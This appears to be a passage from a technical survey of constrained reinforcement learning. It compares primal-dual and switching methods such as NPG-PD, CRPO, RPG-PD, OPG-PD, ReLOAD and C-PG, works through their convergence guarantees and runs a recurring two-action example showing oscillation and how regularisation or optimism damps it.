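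To bound the cost, the proof compares the multipliers with the fixed value C = 2/((1 − γ)ξ) at the top of their interval. If the average cost exceeds the limit, this comparison gives

average shortfall in return + C × average excess cost ≤ δ,

where δ contains terms proportional to η₂ and to 1/(η₂T). A larger multiplier step shrinks one and enlarges the other, and η₂ of order 1/√T balances them. The average excess could still be large if the average return were far above the best feasible return. But some single policy has exactly the average return and the average cost, because visitation frequencies form a convex set, and exceeding the limit can raise its return by at most λ* per unit of excess. Since C is at least twice λ*, the average excess is at most 2δ/C.

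This argument bounds only averages. The return and the cost need not improve at every update, since an update can improve one by worsening the other.

### CRPO: switching between reward and cost

Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (*CRPO*; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) does not use multipliers. At each iteration, the algorithm estimates the current policy's expected costs. If every estimate is at most its limit plus a tolerance η, the algorithm adds the policy to a list of candidates and takes one step to increase the return. Otherwise, it picks any cost whose estimate exceeds its limit by more than η and takes one step to reduce that cost. At the end, it outputs a policy drawn uniformly from the candidates.

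In the two-action example with a tolerance of 0.03 and steps that change θ by 0.1, three cost steps bring p from 0.5 to 0.426, which passes the check. A reward step then raises p to 0.450, a cost step returns it to 0.426, and the two alternate from then on. The policy never converges, but it stays within this narrow range, and every candidate has p = 0.426.

In the tabular setting with natural-gradient steps, Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the return shortfall and the excess cost of the drawn policy are both at most of order

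√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T)

in expectation over the draw, where |S| is the number of states. Unlike the bound for NPG-PD, this one grows with the size of the problem. The proof has to rule out a run that spends nearly all its updates on costs and leaves few candidates. Each cost step starts from a policy whose cost is clearly above that of the best feasible policy, so it makes some progress towards that policy, and the initial distance limits how many such steps there can be. With a suitable tolerance, either there are many candidates or their average return is already at least the best feasible one.

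The guarantee on cost is stronger than NPG-PD's. Every candidate has passed the check, so its true cost exceeds the limit by at most the tolerance plus the estimation error, and the guarantee does not rely on low-cost candidates to offset high-cost ones. But the return bound holds only on average over the candidates. Neither bound covers the last policy, which may have failed the check. The policies that failed the check also acted in the environment during training.

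Xu and colleagues argue that CRPO reacts faster than primal-dual methods, which keep reducing a cost after it has met its limit until the multiplier falls. They compared it with a primal-dual baseline on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, with ten random seeds. CRPO kept the costs close to their limits, while the baseline enforced the limits too strictly or too loosely and got less reward. The tasks were small, and the baseline was sensitive to the step size of its multipliers, although the comparison used the best-tuned value. Xu and colleagues also claimed that, with neural networks, CRPO's constraint violation shrinks faster than NPG-PD's, at a rate of 1/√T against T^(−1/4), but the later analysis of NPG-PD removed that difference.

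### Zero violation on average

An average-iterate bound allows the average cost to exceed the limit by a small amount. In methods published in 2022 and 2023, Bai and colleagues removed this excess in the usual way, by setting a slightly tighter limit during training.

In the two-action example, tightening the limit from 0.4 to 0.35 leaves a Slater margin of 0.35. The NPG-PD constraint bound falls to 0.05 after about 7,250 updates, and the average cost is then at most 0.4. The tightening lowers the return by 0.05, because the optimal multiplier is 1. Ding and colleagues prove for NPG-PD in general that the number of updates remains of order 1/ε² and that tightening the limit by ε lowers the best achievable return by at most 2ε/((1 − γ)ξ). This loss can be substantial when the Slater margin is small, and the tightening must be smaller than the margin.

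The 2022 method works with visitation frequencies in problems with finitely many states, and its guarantee applies to the policy induced by their average. The 2023 method is a conservative version of NPG-PD for general policy classes. Ding and colleagues list it as needing on the order of 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ sampled episodes, up to approximation errors. In both methods, the guarantee of zero violation applies to an average, so individual policies in the run may exceed the original limit by any amount.

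### Oscillation in the two-action example

If the policy in the example follows the ordinary gradient of the Lagrangian in p and the multiplier follows its own, they change at the rates

p' = 1 − λ and λ' = p − 0.4.

When the multiplier λ is below 1, p rises. Once p is above the limit of 0.4, λ rises too, but p keeps rising until λ passes 1. By then p is well above the limit. As p falls back to 0.4, λ keeps rising, and because λ is still above 1 when p gets there, p continues to fall below the limit. In continuous time, the pair (p, λ) moves in a circle around the optimum (0.4, 1) and never gets closer to it.

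Training takes discrete steps. Updating p and λ simultaneously with step size 0.1 multiplies their distance from the optimum by √1.01 at each step, or by about 2.7 over 200 steps. If the update to λ uses the new p, the two values stay on a closed, nearly circular curve and complete a turn about every 63 steps. The table shows both versions starting from p = 0.5 and λ = 1.

| After 200 steps of size 0.1 | Simultaneous | Alternating |
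|---|---|---|
| Distance from the optimum (0.10 at the start) | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Highest p during the run | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Average p | 0.412 | 0.405 |

The average is close to 0.4 in both cases because each step changes λ by 0.1 times the excess cost. The average excess therefore equals the total change in λ divided by 0.1 × 200. As long as λ stays within a fixed range, the average excess shrinks as the run gets longer, however widely p swings. Simultaneous steps of a fixed size would eventually drive p and λ to the edges of their ranges. With a step size of 1/√T, their distance from the optimum grows by a factor of only about 1.65 over T steps, so the average still approaches the optimum.

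NPG-PD swings much further with the step sizes from its theorem, which are η₁ = 2 log 2 and η₂ = 0.1 for T = 100. A run from p = 0.5 and λ = 0 goes as follows.

| Update | p | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| 37 | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 1.65 |
| 80 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 97 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 99 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

The Lagrange multiplier takes 18 updates to reach 1, and by then θ is about 14. Undoing this increase in θ takes almost as many updates again, while the multiplier continues to rise. Only three of the 100 policies have p between 0.3 and 0.5, but the average p is 0.388, so the average return is within 0.012 of the best and the average cost is below the limit. This is far better than the theorem guarantees, since both bounds are about 0.4 at T = 100. The final policy plays A 92 per cent of the time.

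Lu and colleagues plot the same kind of oscillation for NPG-PD on a constrained problem with one state and two actions. Later methods damp it by regularising the policy, the multipliers or both.

### What deploying an average requires

A system that draws a new policy for every episode has to store all the policies. A network with a million weights takes about 4 megabytes in single precision, so 10,000 of them take about 40 gigabytes. The system can instead choose an update number at random before training and save only the policy from that update, but it then uses that one policy permanently. In the 100-update run above, there is a 35 per cent chance that this policy plays A more than 90 per cent of the time and so incurs more than twice the permitted cost.

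Drawing a policy for each episode doesn't make the individual policies safer. In the same run, 41 policies exceed the limit and 59 stay below it. The average signed excess is −0.012, which counts as no violation. If slack in one policy cannot cancel excess in another, the average excess is 0.22, more than half the limit. Whether the cancellation is acceptable depends on what the cost measures. Energy savings in one episode can reasonably offset extra use in another, but a collision-free episode does not undo a collision.

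For small problems, the average can be turned into a single policy with exactly the average return and cost. In each state, this policy chooses each action in proportion to its visitation frequency, averaged over all the policies. In the 100-update run, it is p = 0.388. Finding the visitation frequencies of every policy requires a model of the environment or a great deal of sampling. The method also requires a table over all states, which neural-network policies for large or continuous state spaces don't have.

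## 2022 to 2023: the first guarantees for the final policy

In the two-action example, ordinary gradient steps leave the policy and the multiplier circling the optimum or drifting away from it. Researchers found two ways to stop this, regularisation and optimism. Regularisation adds terms to the Lagrangian that damp the motion. Optimism keeps the Lagrangian unchanged and corrects each step for how the gradient is changing.

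### Entropy as friction

Entropy regularisation rewards the policy for being random. It adds τH to the expected return that the policy maximises, where H is the discounted entropy of the policy's actions and τ > 0 sets the weight. In the example, H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. If p and λ follow the gradient in continuous time, p now changes at the rate

p' = 1 − λ − τ log(p/(1 − p)).

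The new term pushes p down harder as p rises and less hard as p falls, so it always opposes the current movement. With τ = 0.1, each turn reduces the distance from the resting point to about a quarter of its previous value.

The resting point is also unique. Without entropy, every policy is equally good at λ = 1. With entropy, each multiplier has exactly one best policy, which in the example is

p(λ) = 1/(1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)).

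This curve falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as λ passes 1, whereas the unregularised solution jumps. At τ = 0.1, the curve equals the limit of 0.4 at λ = 1.04, and a solver can compute the right random policy from this multiplier.

The entropy term introduces a bias. In the example, the limit fixes p, so entropy shifts only the multiplier. In a larger problem, the policy also gives some probability to inferior actions, which lowers the return by at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ). With ten actions and γ = 0.99, the return can reach 100, and keeping this bound below 1 requires τ below about 0.0043.

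However, a small τ makes the curve steep. At τ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in λ moves p by about 0.024. At τ = 0.01, the same error moves p from 0.4 to 0.20 or 0.64, depending on its sign. Methods that rely on entropy therefore need a more accurate multiplier as they reduce the bias, which slows them down. Ridge regularisation damps the swings by penalising large multipliers, but its bias lets the policy exceed the limit slightly.

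### Solving for the multipliers with an inner loop

In *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021) based a dual descent algorithm on this smooth link between multipliers and policies. The algorithm searches for the best multipliers and solves for the policy at each set it tries. Each outer iteration has three steps.

1. Extrapolate the multipliers along their last movement, μ_t = λ_t + β_t(λ_t − λ_{t−1}), with β_t = (t − 1)/(t + 2).
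2. In an inner loop, use natural policy gradient steps to find the best policy for the regularised Lagrangian at μ_t.
3. Measure that policy's costs and set each multiplier to μ_t + α(J_i − b_i), clipped to a known interval.

The extrapolation is Nesterov acceleration, a standard way to speed up gradient descent on smooth convex functions. With the recommended step size, each inner step makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q is the regularised value of taking a and then following the current policy. In theory, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, so reaching accuracy δ takes on the order of log(1/δ)/(1 − γ) inner steps. After the last outer iteration, one more inner loop produces the policy to deploy.

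Acceleration requires a smooth dual function, and Ying and colleagues prove that entropy makes it smooth. Their smoothness constant is proportional to 1/(τ(1 − γ)³d), where d is the smallest discounted share of time that any policy spends in any state. The theorem assumes that d is positive, which is true under the coverage assumption that the starting distribution gives every state positive probability. If a robot always starts at its charging dock and some policy never leaves the dock, d is zero.

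After T outer iterations, the dual error is of order 1/(τT²). A dual error of e puts the policy within order √(e/τ) of the regularised optimum, so the policy's distance from that optimum is of order 1/(τT). For a fixed τ, reaching an error of ε in the regularised problem therefore takes on the order of 1/ε updates, up to logarithmic factors. The original problem takes on the order of 1/ε² updates, because τ has to shrink in proportion to ε. The earlier average-iterate results have the same order, but this guarantee covers a single policy.

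With only one constraint, the dual problem can be solved by bisection on an interval. If the best policy for the midpoint multiplier exceeds the limit, the optimal multiplier is in the upper half; otherwise, in the lower half. In the example with τ = 0.1, the method's interval runs from 0 to about 5.3. Ten halvings reduce its width to about 0.005, across which p varies by about 0.013. The total number of updates grows only as log²(1/ε), even for the original problem.

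*Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) describes a related method, AR-CPO, which combines entropy with a ridge penalty of strength ω on the multipliers. If L is the smoothness constant of the dual function, each accelerated update multiplies the error bound by 1 − √(ω/(2L)), compared with 1 − ω/L for plain gradient descent. At ω/L = 1/10,000, about 140 accelerated updates reduce the bound as much as 10,000 plain ones. But AR-CPO outputs an average over the policies in its history, as Ding and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper, so it gives no guarantee for the last one.

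*Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022) extends bisection to several constraints. It keeps the entropy-regularised inner loop and replaces the accelerated search with Vaidya's cutting-plane method, which maintains a region of multipliers that contains the optimum. At each step, the method solves for the policy at a central point of the region, then uses the sign and size of each excess cost to determine which side of that point to discard. This approach suits problems with few constraints because the region has one dimension per constraint.

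The convergence is linear, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but this factor is extremely close to 1. The total number of policy updates grows as log²(1/ε) for a fixed number of constraints m. The bound on the dual error is proportional to exp(−ζT/(2m)), and the theorem requires the parameter ζ to be at most 10⁻⁷. Halving the bound therefore takes at least about 14 million cutting-plane steps per constraint. With one constraint and rewards up to 1, the bound starts above 10 million and stays above 1 for more than 300 million steps.

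Gladin and colleagues calculate that their bound beats the earlier ones, up to logarithmic factors, once ε is below about ζ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9 this is 10⁻⁵, in a problem where the return can be as high as 10, so Lu and colleagues list the result with the caveat that its rate holds only when ε is very small. The advantage is also limited to the number of updates. Each inner solution must be accurate to order ε², which brings the estimated number of samples to order 1/ε⁴. An average-iterate method that Liu and colleagues published in 2021 needs only order 1/ε³, estimated the same way.

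The algorithm works better than its bound implies. Gladin and colleagues estimate that ζ is around 0.1 in practice. They tested the algorithm on Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-link arm, with two added constraints. The policy was a neural network, which the theorem doesn't cover. Over ten random seeds, the algorithm earned more total reward than AR-CPO and converged about as fast. When they discounted rewards and costs, it converged faster, using 40 policy steps per multiplier update. AR-CPO did best with one policy step per update, and more steps did not speed it up.

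### RPG-PD: one policy update per multiplier update

Inner loops bring back the tuning problem of two time scales, since the user has to decide how accurately to solve each inner problem. Ding and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the simpler scheme that practitioners use, with one policy update and one multiplier update per iteration and the same step size for both. Their regularised method, RPG-PD, adds entropy for the policy and a ridge penalty for the multiplier, both with weight τ. The updates are

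π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) exp(η Q_t(s, a))

λ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)λ_t + η(J_1(π_t) − b).

Q_t is the action value for a modified reward, namely the reward minus λ_t times the cost minus τ log π_t(a | s). The last term makes rarely chosen actions more attractive. After each update, the method projects the policy so that every action keeps a small minimum probability, which keeps the logarithm bounded. It also clips the multiplier to the interval that Slater's condition provides.

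The proof follows a single distance Φ_t, which adds the squared error of the multiplier to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the regularised optimal policy and the current one. After t updates,

Φ_{t+1} ≤ e^(−ητt) Φ_1 + (η/τ) × constant.

The friction shrinks the first term at rate ητ. The second term is the size of the neighbourhood that the iterates reach, where they may stay without converging because steps of a fixed size keep overshooting. A smaller η shrinks the neighbourhood but slows the approach. A smaller τ reduces the bias but weakens the friction, which slows the approach and enlarges the neighbourhood.

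Balancing all three effects gives τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴, so the number of updates is of order 1/ε⁶. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is a million updates for ε = 0.1 and 10¹² for ε = 0.01, compared with 100 and 10,000 under the average-iterate bound for NPG-PD. In return, the guarantee applies to every policy after that point, so training can stop at any later update. The bound depends only logarithmically on the number of actions and not at all on the number of states.

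RPG-PD also has a version for large state spaces. It uses log-linear policies, whose action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. The count is still 1/ε⁶ if the error in fitting the action values is of order ε⁸ or smaller. At ε = 0.1 this means an error of about 10⁻⁸, which few sets of features will achieve in practice.

Training with a slightly tighter limit makes the last policy satisfy the original limit with no violation, provided ε is small enough and training has run long enough. This guarantee is stronger than zero violation on average, but it still permits violations earlier in the run, a problem that Müller and colleagues took up in 2024.

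### Optimistic steps

Optimism needs no extra terms in the objective, so it introduces no bias. An ordinary method steps along the current gradient g_k. An optimistic one steps along

2g_k − g_{k−1} = g_k + (g_k − g_{k−1}),

the gradient one would expect next if it keeps changing as it did in the last step. Researchers had already used this idea for other two-player problems, including generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, applied it to constrained reinforcement learning.

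In the two-action example, the optimistic updates are

p_{k+1} = p_k + η[2(1 − λ_k) − (1 − λ_{k−1})]

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η[2(p_k − 0.4) − (p_{k−1} − 0.4)].

The table compares them with ordinary simultaneous updates. Both methods start from p = 0.5 and λ = 1 and use a step size of 0.4. Their first step is the same because there is no earlier gradient.

| Step | Ordinary: p, λ | Distance from optimum | Optimistic: p, λ | Distance from optimum |
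|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.500, 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.500, 1.040 | 0.108 | 0.500, 1.040 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 0.484, 1.080 | 0.116 | 0.468, 1.080 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.407, 1.134 | 0.135 | 0.376, 1.083 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.298, 1.118 | 0.156 | 0.336, 1.024 | 0.068 |
| 8 | 0.220, 1.018 | 0.181 | 0.354, 0.971 | 0.055 |

At step 2, the optimistic method already adjusts for the rise in λ, so it lowers p twice as far. An ordinary step runs at right angles to the line from the current point to the optimum, so it ends outside the circle, and its distance from the optimum grows by a factor of about 1 + η²/2. The change in the gradient from one step to the next points inwards, and adding it moves the pair inwards by about η² times the distance, which makes the net factor about 1 − η²/2. With the earlier step size of 0.1, 200 optimistic steps reduce the distance from 0.10 to 0.037, while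 200 ordinary simultaneous steps increase it to 0.27.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the multiplier optimistic is not enough in general, though it would be convenient because the policy could be left to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the example, one optimistic player supplies only half of the inward pull. That half cancels the outward drift almost exactly, so the two players keep circling.

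Their convergence theorem applies to visitation frequencies, in which the Lagrangian is linear. For step sizes below 1/2, the latest pair of visitation frequencies and multipliers converges to a saddle point, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. A companion theorem gives a linear rate under strong monotonicity, but the Lagrangian of a CMDP doesn't meet this condition because it is linear in each argument. Each update also requires a model of the environment to find the best point in the set of achievable visitation frequencies. Their experiments used a version that updates a policy directly, and this version has no convergence proof.

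### OPG-PD and the constants in its rate

Ding and colleagues supplied such a proof for a different optimistic method, OPG-PD. It keeps a base pair (π̂_t, λ̂_t) and a predicted pair (π_t, λ_t). In each state, the policy updates are

π_t = projection of π̂_t + η Q_{t−1}

π̂_{t+1} = projection of π̂_t + η Q_t,

where Q_t contains the action values for the reward minus λ_t times the cost, and the projection returns the nearest valid probabilities. The multipliers follow the same pattern with the excess cost in place of Q. The method first predicts the next pair from the last gradient, then takes the real step from the base pair with the gradient at the prediction. When no projection is active, the predicted pairs follow the 2g_k − g_{k−1} rule exactly.

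The squared distance to the set of optimal policies and multipliers shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + C) per update, so finding an ε-optimal policy takes on the order of log²(1/ε) updates. The theorem assumes coverage and that all optimal policies visit the states with the same frequencies. Earlier proofs for two-player games with states treat each state as a separate small game. That approach fails here because a CMDP may have no policy that is best from every starting state, so the proof weights the states by how often the optimal policy visits them.

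Everything depends on the size of C, which except in very easy cases is proportional to

η² (1 − γ)² c² ρ_min³ / (|S| |A| κ² (1 + 1/((1 − γ)ξ))²).

Here ρ_min is the smallest starting probability of any state, and ξ is the slack of some safe policy. κ grows with the largest ratio of the time a policy spends in a state to that state's starting probability. The constant c depends on the problem, and the theorem guarantees only that it is positive. The step size η must be at most (1 − γ)³/(4|A|), among other limits.

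For a problem with 20 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9, a slack of 1 and a uniform starting distribution, the step size can be at most 0.000025 if κ takes its worst value. Even with c = 1, C is then below 10⁻²⁴, and the theorem guarantees that the squared distance halves only after more than 10²⁴ updates. If some state has a starting probability of zero, the bound does not guarantee convergence. This is why Lu and colleagues describe the rate as depending on potentially unbounded constants.

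Most of this pessimism comes from the proof, but some of the dependence is real. Suppose action A in the example costs 0.01 instead of 1 and the limit is 0.004. The best policy is still p = 0.4, but the optimal multiplier is now 100. Each player's gradient responds to the other a hundredth as strongly, so the inward pull is 10,000 times weaker. With a step size of 0.1, halving the distance takes about 1.4 million optimistic steps instead of 137. Rescaling the cost can fix this case, but it doesn't help with rarely visited states or nearly tied policies.

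In a simulated CMDP with a uniform starting distribution, OPG-PD converged much faster than its theorem guarantees. The distance to the optimal policy fell exponentially for step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The largest step size exceeds the theorem's cap in any problem with two or more actions, whatever the discount factor. RPG-PD oscillated at first, then settled at a slightly lower return because of its regularisation. OPG-PD and RPG-PD both met the constraint at the end, but the final policy of NPG-PD violated it. A fourth method adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule from engineering. It barely oscillated but ended well short of the best return.

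### ReLOAD with neural networks

The oscillation is easy to miss in deep reinforcement learning. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single run, the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The learning curves averaged over several runs looked stable because the swings happened at different times in different runs and cancelled out.

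An optimistic update compares two successive gradients, but in deep reinforcement learning much of the difference between them comes from computing each on a different batch of experience. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous value network, evaluates the old and new networks on the same batch, and uses twice the new values minus the old ones. It also limits how far the policy can move in one update. Storing the previous gradient instead worked nearly as well in a two-state problem but clearly worse on larger control tasks.

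In one test, a paddle had to catch falling balls and could spend only a limited time on the left side of the screen. The standard agent switched back and forth between staying too long on the left to catch balls and ignoring every ball that fell there. The ReLOAD agent learned to wait on the right until the last moment. Averaging the network's parameters could not replace ReLOAD. In the two-state problem, the average over past policies converged when the agent stored them in a table but not when it used a neural network.

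Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the limits in an existing benchmark, the Real-World RL Suite, were extreme enough to prevent oscillation. When a limit is very strict or very loose, either the constraint or the reward dominates, and a nearly deterministic policy is close to optimal. They therefore assembled five tasks that do cause oscillation, with limits on the height, speed or joint torque of simulated bodies. ReLOAD ended with a higher average score than every alternative on all five tasks, over eight random seeds. The alternatives included ordinary Lagrangian training, a PID controller and a multiplier fixed at the average value that ordinary training had learned. The fixed multiplier's weaker results agree with the theory that a good multiplier alone does not determine the policy. On the height-limited task, ReLOAD produced a walker that moved forward on its knees.

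The score in these tests was the reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit, so a higher score shows a better trade-off but does not establish that the final policy met the limit. The training curves still show swings, though much smaller ones. Each test had only one constraint.

### What limited these results

The table compares the theorems behind the five methods. All of them apply to finite sets of states and actions, and the rates count updates made with exact returns and costs. Ding and colleagues write that they use one constraint only to simplify the notation and that their theory extends to several, but Lu and colleagues list both of that paper's tabular results as covering a single constraint. Lu and colleagues also mark coverage as necessary for the tabular version of RPG-PD, but the table follows the original theorem, which does not assume it.

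| Method | Updates for error ε | Constraints | Assumption about visiting states | Inner loop | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | 1/ε², or log²(1/ε) with one constraint | Several | Every policy visits every state | Yes | Softmax |
| Gladin and colleagues | log²(1/ε), with very large constants | Several | The optimal regularised policies soon forget the starting state (uniform ergodicity) | Yes | Softmax |
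| RPG-PD | 1/ε⁶ | One | None | No | Softmax, or log-linear with very small fitting error |
| OPG-PD | log²(1/ε), with potentially unbounded constants | One | Episodes can start in every state, and optimal visitation frequencies are unique | No | Table of action probabilities |
| ReLOAD | No rate | Several | None | Solves a subproblem over visitation frequencies at each step | Visitation frequencies only |

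## 2024: the C-PG algorithm and its proof

The last-iterate guarantees of 2022 and 2023 rarely apply to robot controllers, which have continuous states and actions and often use a Gaussian policy whose mean is the output of a linear map or a neural network. C-PG, which Montenegro and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, extends the last-iterate guarantee to such problems and to any number of constraints. Its proof assumes gradient domination instead of relying on the special structure of finite problems, so the guarantee covers only problems that satisfy that assumption.

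### One problem for both kinds of exploration

C-PG adjusts a parameter vector v, which contains the parameters θ of a random policy for action-based exploration or the parameters ρ of a hyperpolicy for parameter-based exploration. The constrained problem keeps its usual form, but J_0(v) and each J_i(v) are also averaged over the exploration noise.

The proof uses only the properties of these functions and of their gradient estimates, so it covers both kinds of exploration. The choice between them changes the estimator, its variance and the smoothness constants. Montenegro and colleagues call the action-based version C-PGAE and the parameter-based version C-PGPE. The guarantee applies to the final policy or hyperpolicy before its noise is removed.

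The two-action example looks the same either way. Each episode lasts one step, so choosing A with probability p has the same effect as drawing the policy "always A" with probability p. In both cases v is the single number p.

### The ridge penalty and the primal function

C-PG subtracts a quadratic penalty on the multipliers from the Lagrangian:

L_ω(v, λ) = L(v, λ) − (ω/2) Σ λ_i².

The penalty doesn't involve the policy, so the method also works for a hyperpolicy over deterministic policies, which have no action entropy to reward.

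For a fixed policy, L_ω is a downward parabola in each multiplier, so its maximum is finite even if the policy exceeds a limit. The peak is at

λ̂_i(v) = (J_i(v) − b_i)⁺ / ω,

where (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Substituting these multipliers gives the primal function

H_ω(v) = J_0(v) + (1/(2ω)) Σ ((J_i(v) − b_i)⁺)².

This is the classical quadratic penalty for exceeding a limit. It's finite everywhere, but a small violation costs almost nothing, so its minimum usually lies slightly beyond the limit. In the two-action example,

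H_ω(p) = −p + ((p − 0.4)⁺)² / (2ω).

Above the limit, the slope is −1 + (p − 0.4)/ω, which is zero at p = 0.4 + ω. With ω = 0.05, the regularised optimum is p = 0.45, and its multiplier is 0.05/0.05 = 1, the same as in the original problem. In general, Montenegro and colleagues prove that the violation at the regularised optimum is at most ω‖λ*‖, where ‖λ*‖ is the length of the vector of optimal multipliers in the original problem. In this example, the violation is 0.05, which equals the bound.

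The formula for λ̂ also implies that its length is at most √m J_max/ω if there are m constraints and no expected cost can exceed J_max. C-PG keeps the multipliers within that range, which is 0 to 20 in the example. Earlier methods needed the slack of a safe policy to set such a range.

### The updates

Each iteration changes the parameters first and then the multipliers:

v_{k+1} = v_k − η_v (∇J_0(v_k) + Σ λ_{k,i} ∇J_i(v_k))

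λ_{k+1,i} = λ_{k,i} + η_λ (J_i(v_{k+1}) − b_i − ωλ_{k,i}).

In practice, the algorithm estimates the gradients and expected costs from sampled episodes. After each update, it projects v and λ back into their permitted ranges. The multiplier update uses the costs of the new policy, so each iteration needs two batches of episodes, one before the policy changes and one after.

With exact gradients, one could drop the multipliers and minimise H_ω directly. Sampling makes this difficult because the positive part of a noisy estimate is too large on average. At p = 0.4, the true excess cost and λ̂ are both zero. But a single episode has a cost of 1 with probability 0.4, which gives an estimated multiplier of 0.6/0.05 = 12, and otherwise has a cost of 0, which gives an estimate of 0. The average estimate is therefore 4.8. C-PG reduces this error by changing λ gradually. Apart from clipping, λ is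 a running average of the excess cost over roughly the last 1/(η_λω) iterations, divided by ω.

### A saddle point and gradient domination

The proof assumes that the original Lagrangian has a saddle point within the chosen class of policies or hyperpolicies. This assumption does not require Slater's condition, but Slater's condition gives a numerical bound on ‖λ*‖, which appears in the guarantee.

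The strongest assumption is weak ψ-gradient domination. It requires constants α_1 > 0 and β_1 ≥ 0 such that

‖∇_v L(v, λ)‖^ψ ≥ α_1 (L(v, λ) − min over v' of L(v', λ)) − β_1

for every v and every permitted λ, with ψ between 1 and 2. If β_1 is zero, the gradient can vanish only at a global minimum. A larger ψ keeps the gradient larger near that minimum. With α_1 = 1 and a gap of 0.01, the gradient must be at least 0.01 for ψ = 1 and at least 0.1 for ψ = 2. The case ψ = 2 is known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

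The two-action example satisfies the assumption with ψ = 1, α_1 = 1 and β_1 = 0. Its Lagrangian −p + λ(p − 0.4) has slope λ − 1 in p. For λ below 1, the minimum is at p = 1 and the gap is (1 − λ)(1 − p). For λ above 1, the minimum is at p = 0 and the gap is (λ − 1)p. Neither gap exceeds |λ − 1|, the size of the slope. At λ = 1, the slope and the gap are both zero.

The example does not satisfy the assumption with ψ = 2, because a single constant α_1 has to work for every multiplier. For λ below 1, ψ = 2 would require 1 − λ ≥ α_1(1 − p), and no positive α_1 achieves this for multipliers arbitrarily close to 1. For any one multiplier other than 1, ψ = 2 holds with α_1 = |λ − 1|. Montenegro and colleagues cite a theorem that gives ψ = 2 for finite problems in which the parameters are the policy's outputs in each state. The example shows that the constant in such a result can depend on the reward.

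The largest α_1 that works also depends on the choice of parameters. If p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the slope with respect to θ has an extra factor p(1 − p), and the largest α_1 is the smallest probability that the policy may give to either action. For θ between −7 and 7 this is about 0.0009, and for unlimited θ no positive α_1 works. Montenegro and colleagues list softmax policies in finite problems as satisfying ψ = 1 with β_1 = 0, but this example shows that the action probabilities must also have a positive lower limit.

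Since fixing λ only modifies the reward, a policy class qualifies if it satisfies gradient domination for every reward function, with common constants. For general classes, Montenegro and colleagues rely on Fisher non-degeneracy. Let μ_F > 0 be the minimum change in the action distribution that this condition requires, and let G be the greatest length of the score. Let ε_bias be the mean squared error of the best fit to the advantage function by a weighted sum of the score's components. Then

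gap ≤ (G/μ_F) ‖gradient‖ + √ε_bias / (1 − γ).

This is domination with ψ = 1, α_1 = μ_F/G and β_1/α_1 = √ε_bias/(1 − γ). The paper prints α_1 as G/μ_F, which is the coefficient in the rearranged inequality above. The error ε_bias is small for rich policy classes, but the modified reward contains multipliers as large as order 1/ω. The fitting error scales with these multipliers, so the residual β_1/α_1 can grow as ω shrinks.

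### Smoothness and variance

C-PG also needs limits on how abruptly the objective can change. The constant L_1 limits how fast the expected costs change with v, and L_3 limits how fast the Lagrangian's gradient changes with λ. L_2 is the smoothness constant of the Lagrangian in v. L_2 can grow as 1/ω, because the Lagrangian contains costs multiplied by λ. The smoothness constant of H_ω is then at most

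L_H = L_2 + L_1²/ω.

In the two-action example, L_1 and L_3 are both 1, and L_2 is 0 because everything is linear in p. L_H is therefore 20 at ω = 0.05.

The gradient estimates must be unbiased and have bounded variance. The variance bound V_λ for the expected costs does not depend on ω, but the bound V_v for the policy gradient grows as 1/ω², again because of the multipliers. In the example, the gradient estimate from one episode is (λ − 1)/p after action A and 0 after action B. Its variance is (λ − 1)²(1 − p)/p, which is unbounded unless p stays away from zero. If p is at least 0.1, the variance can reach 3,249 at λ = 20 but is zero at λ = 1. A run that stays near the saddle point can therefore have a variance far below the theorem's bound.

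### From the potential to return and cost

The proof follows a single number, the potential P_k = a_k + χb_k, where

a_k = E[H_ω(v_k)] − min H_ω

b_k = E[H_ω(v_k) − L_ω(v_k, λ_k)].

Here a_k measures how far the policy is from the regularised optimum, and b_k measures how far the multipliers are from λ̂(v_k). Neither can be negative, and b_k is unrelated to the cost limits b_i. The weight χ is a constant below 1/5. For example, at p = 0.5, λ = 1 and ω = 0.05, a_k and b_k both equal 0.025, so χ = 0.1 gives a potential of 0.0275.

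Montenegro and colleagues prove that if P_k is at most ε, then

expected shortfall in return ≤ ε + (ω/2)‖λ*‖²

expected excess of each cost over its limit ≤ 4ε + ω‖λ*‖.

The expectation is over training runs, and the excess counts as zero whenever a cost is below its limit.

The bound on return has a short proof that also removes the ω term. The best feasible policy incurs no penalty, so the minimum of H_ω is at most J_0(best). J_0 is at most H_ω for any policy, including v_k. The shortfall is therefore at most a_k, which is at most ε.

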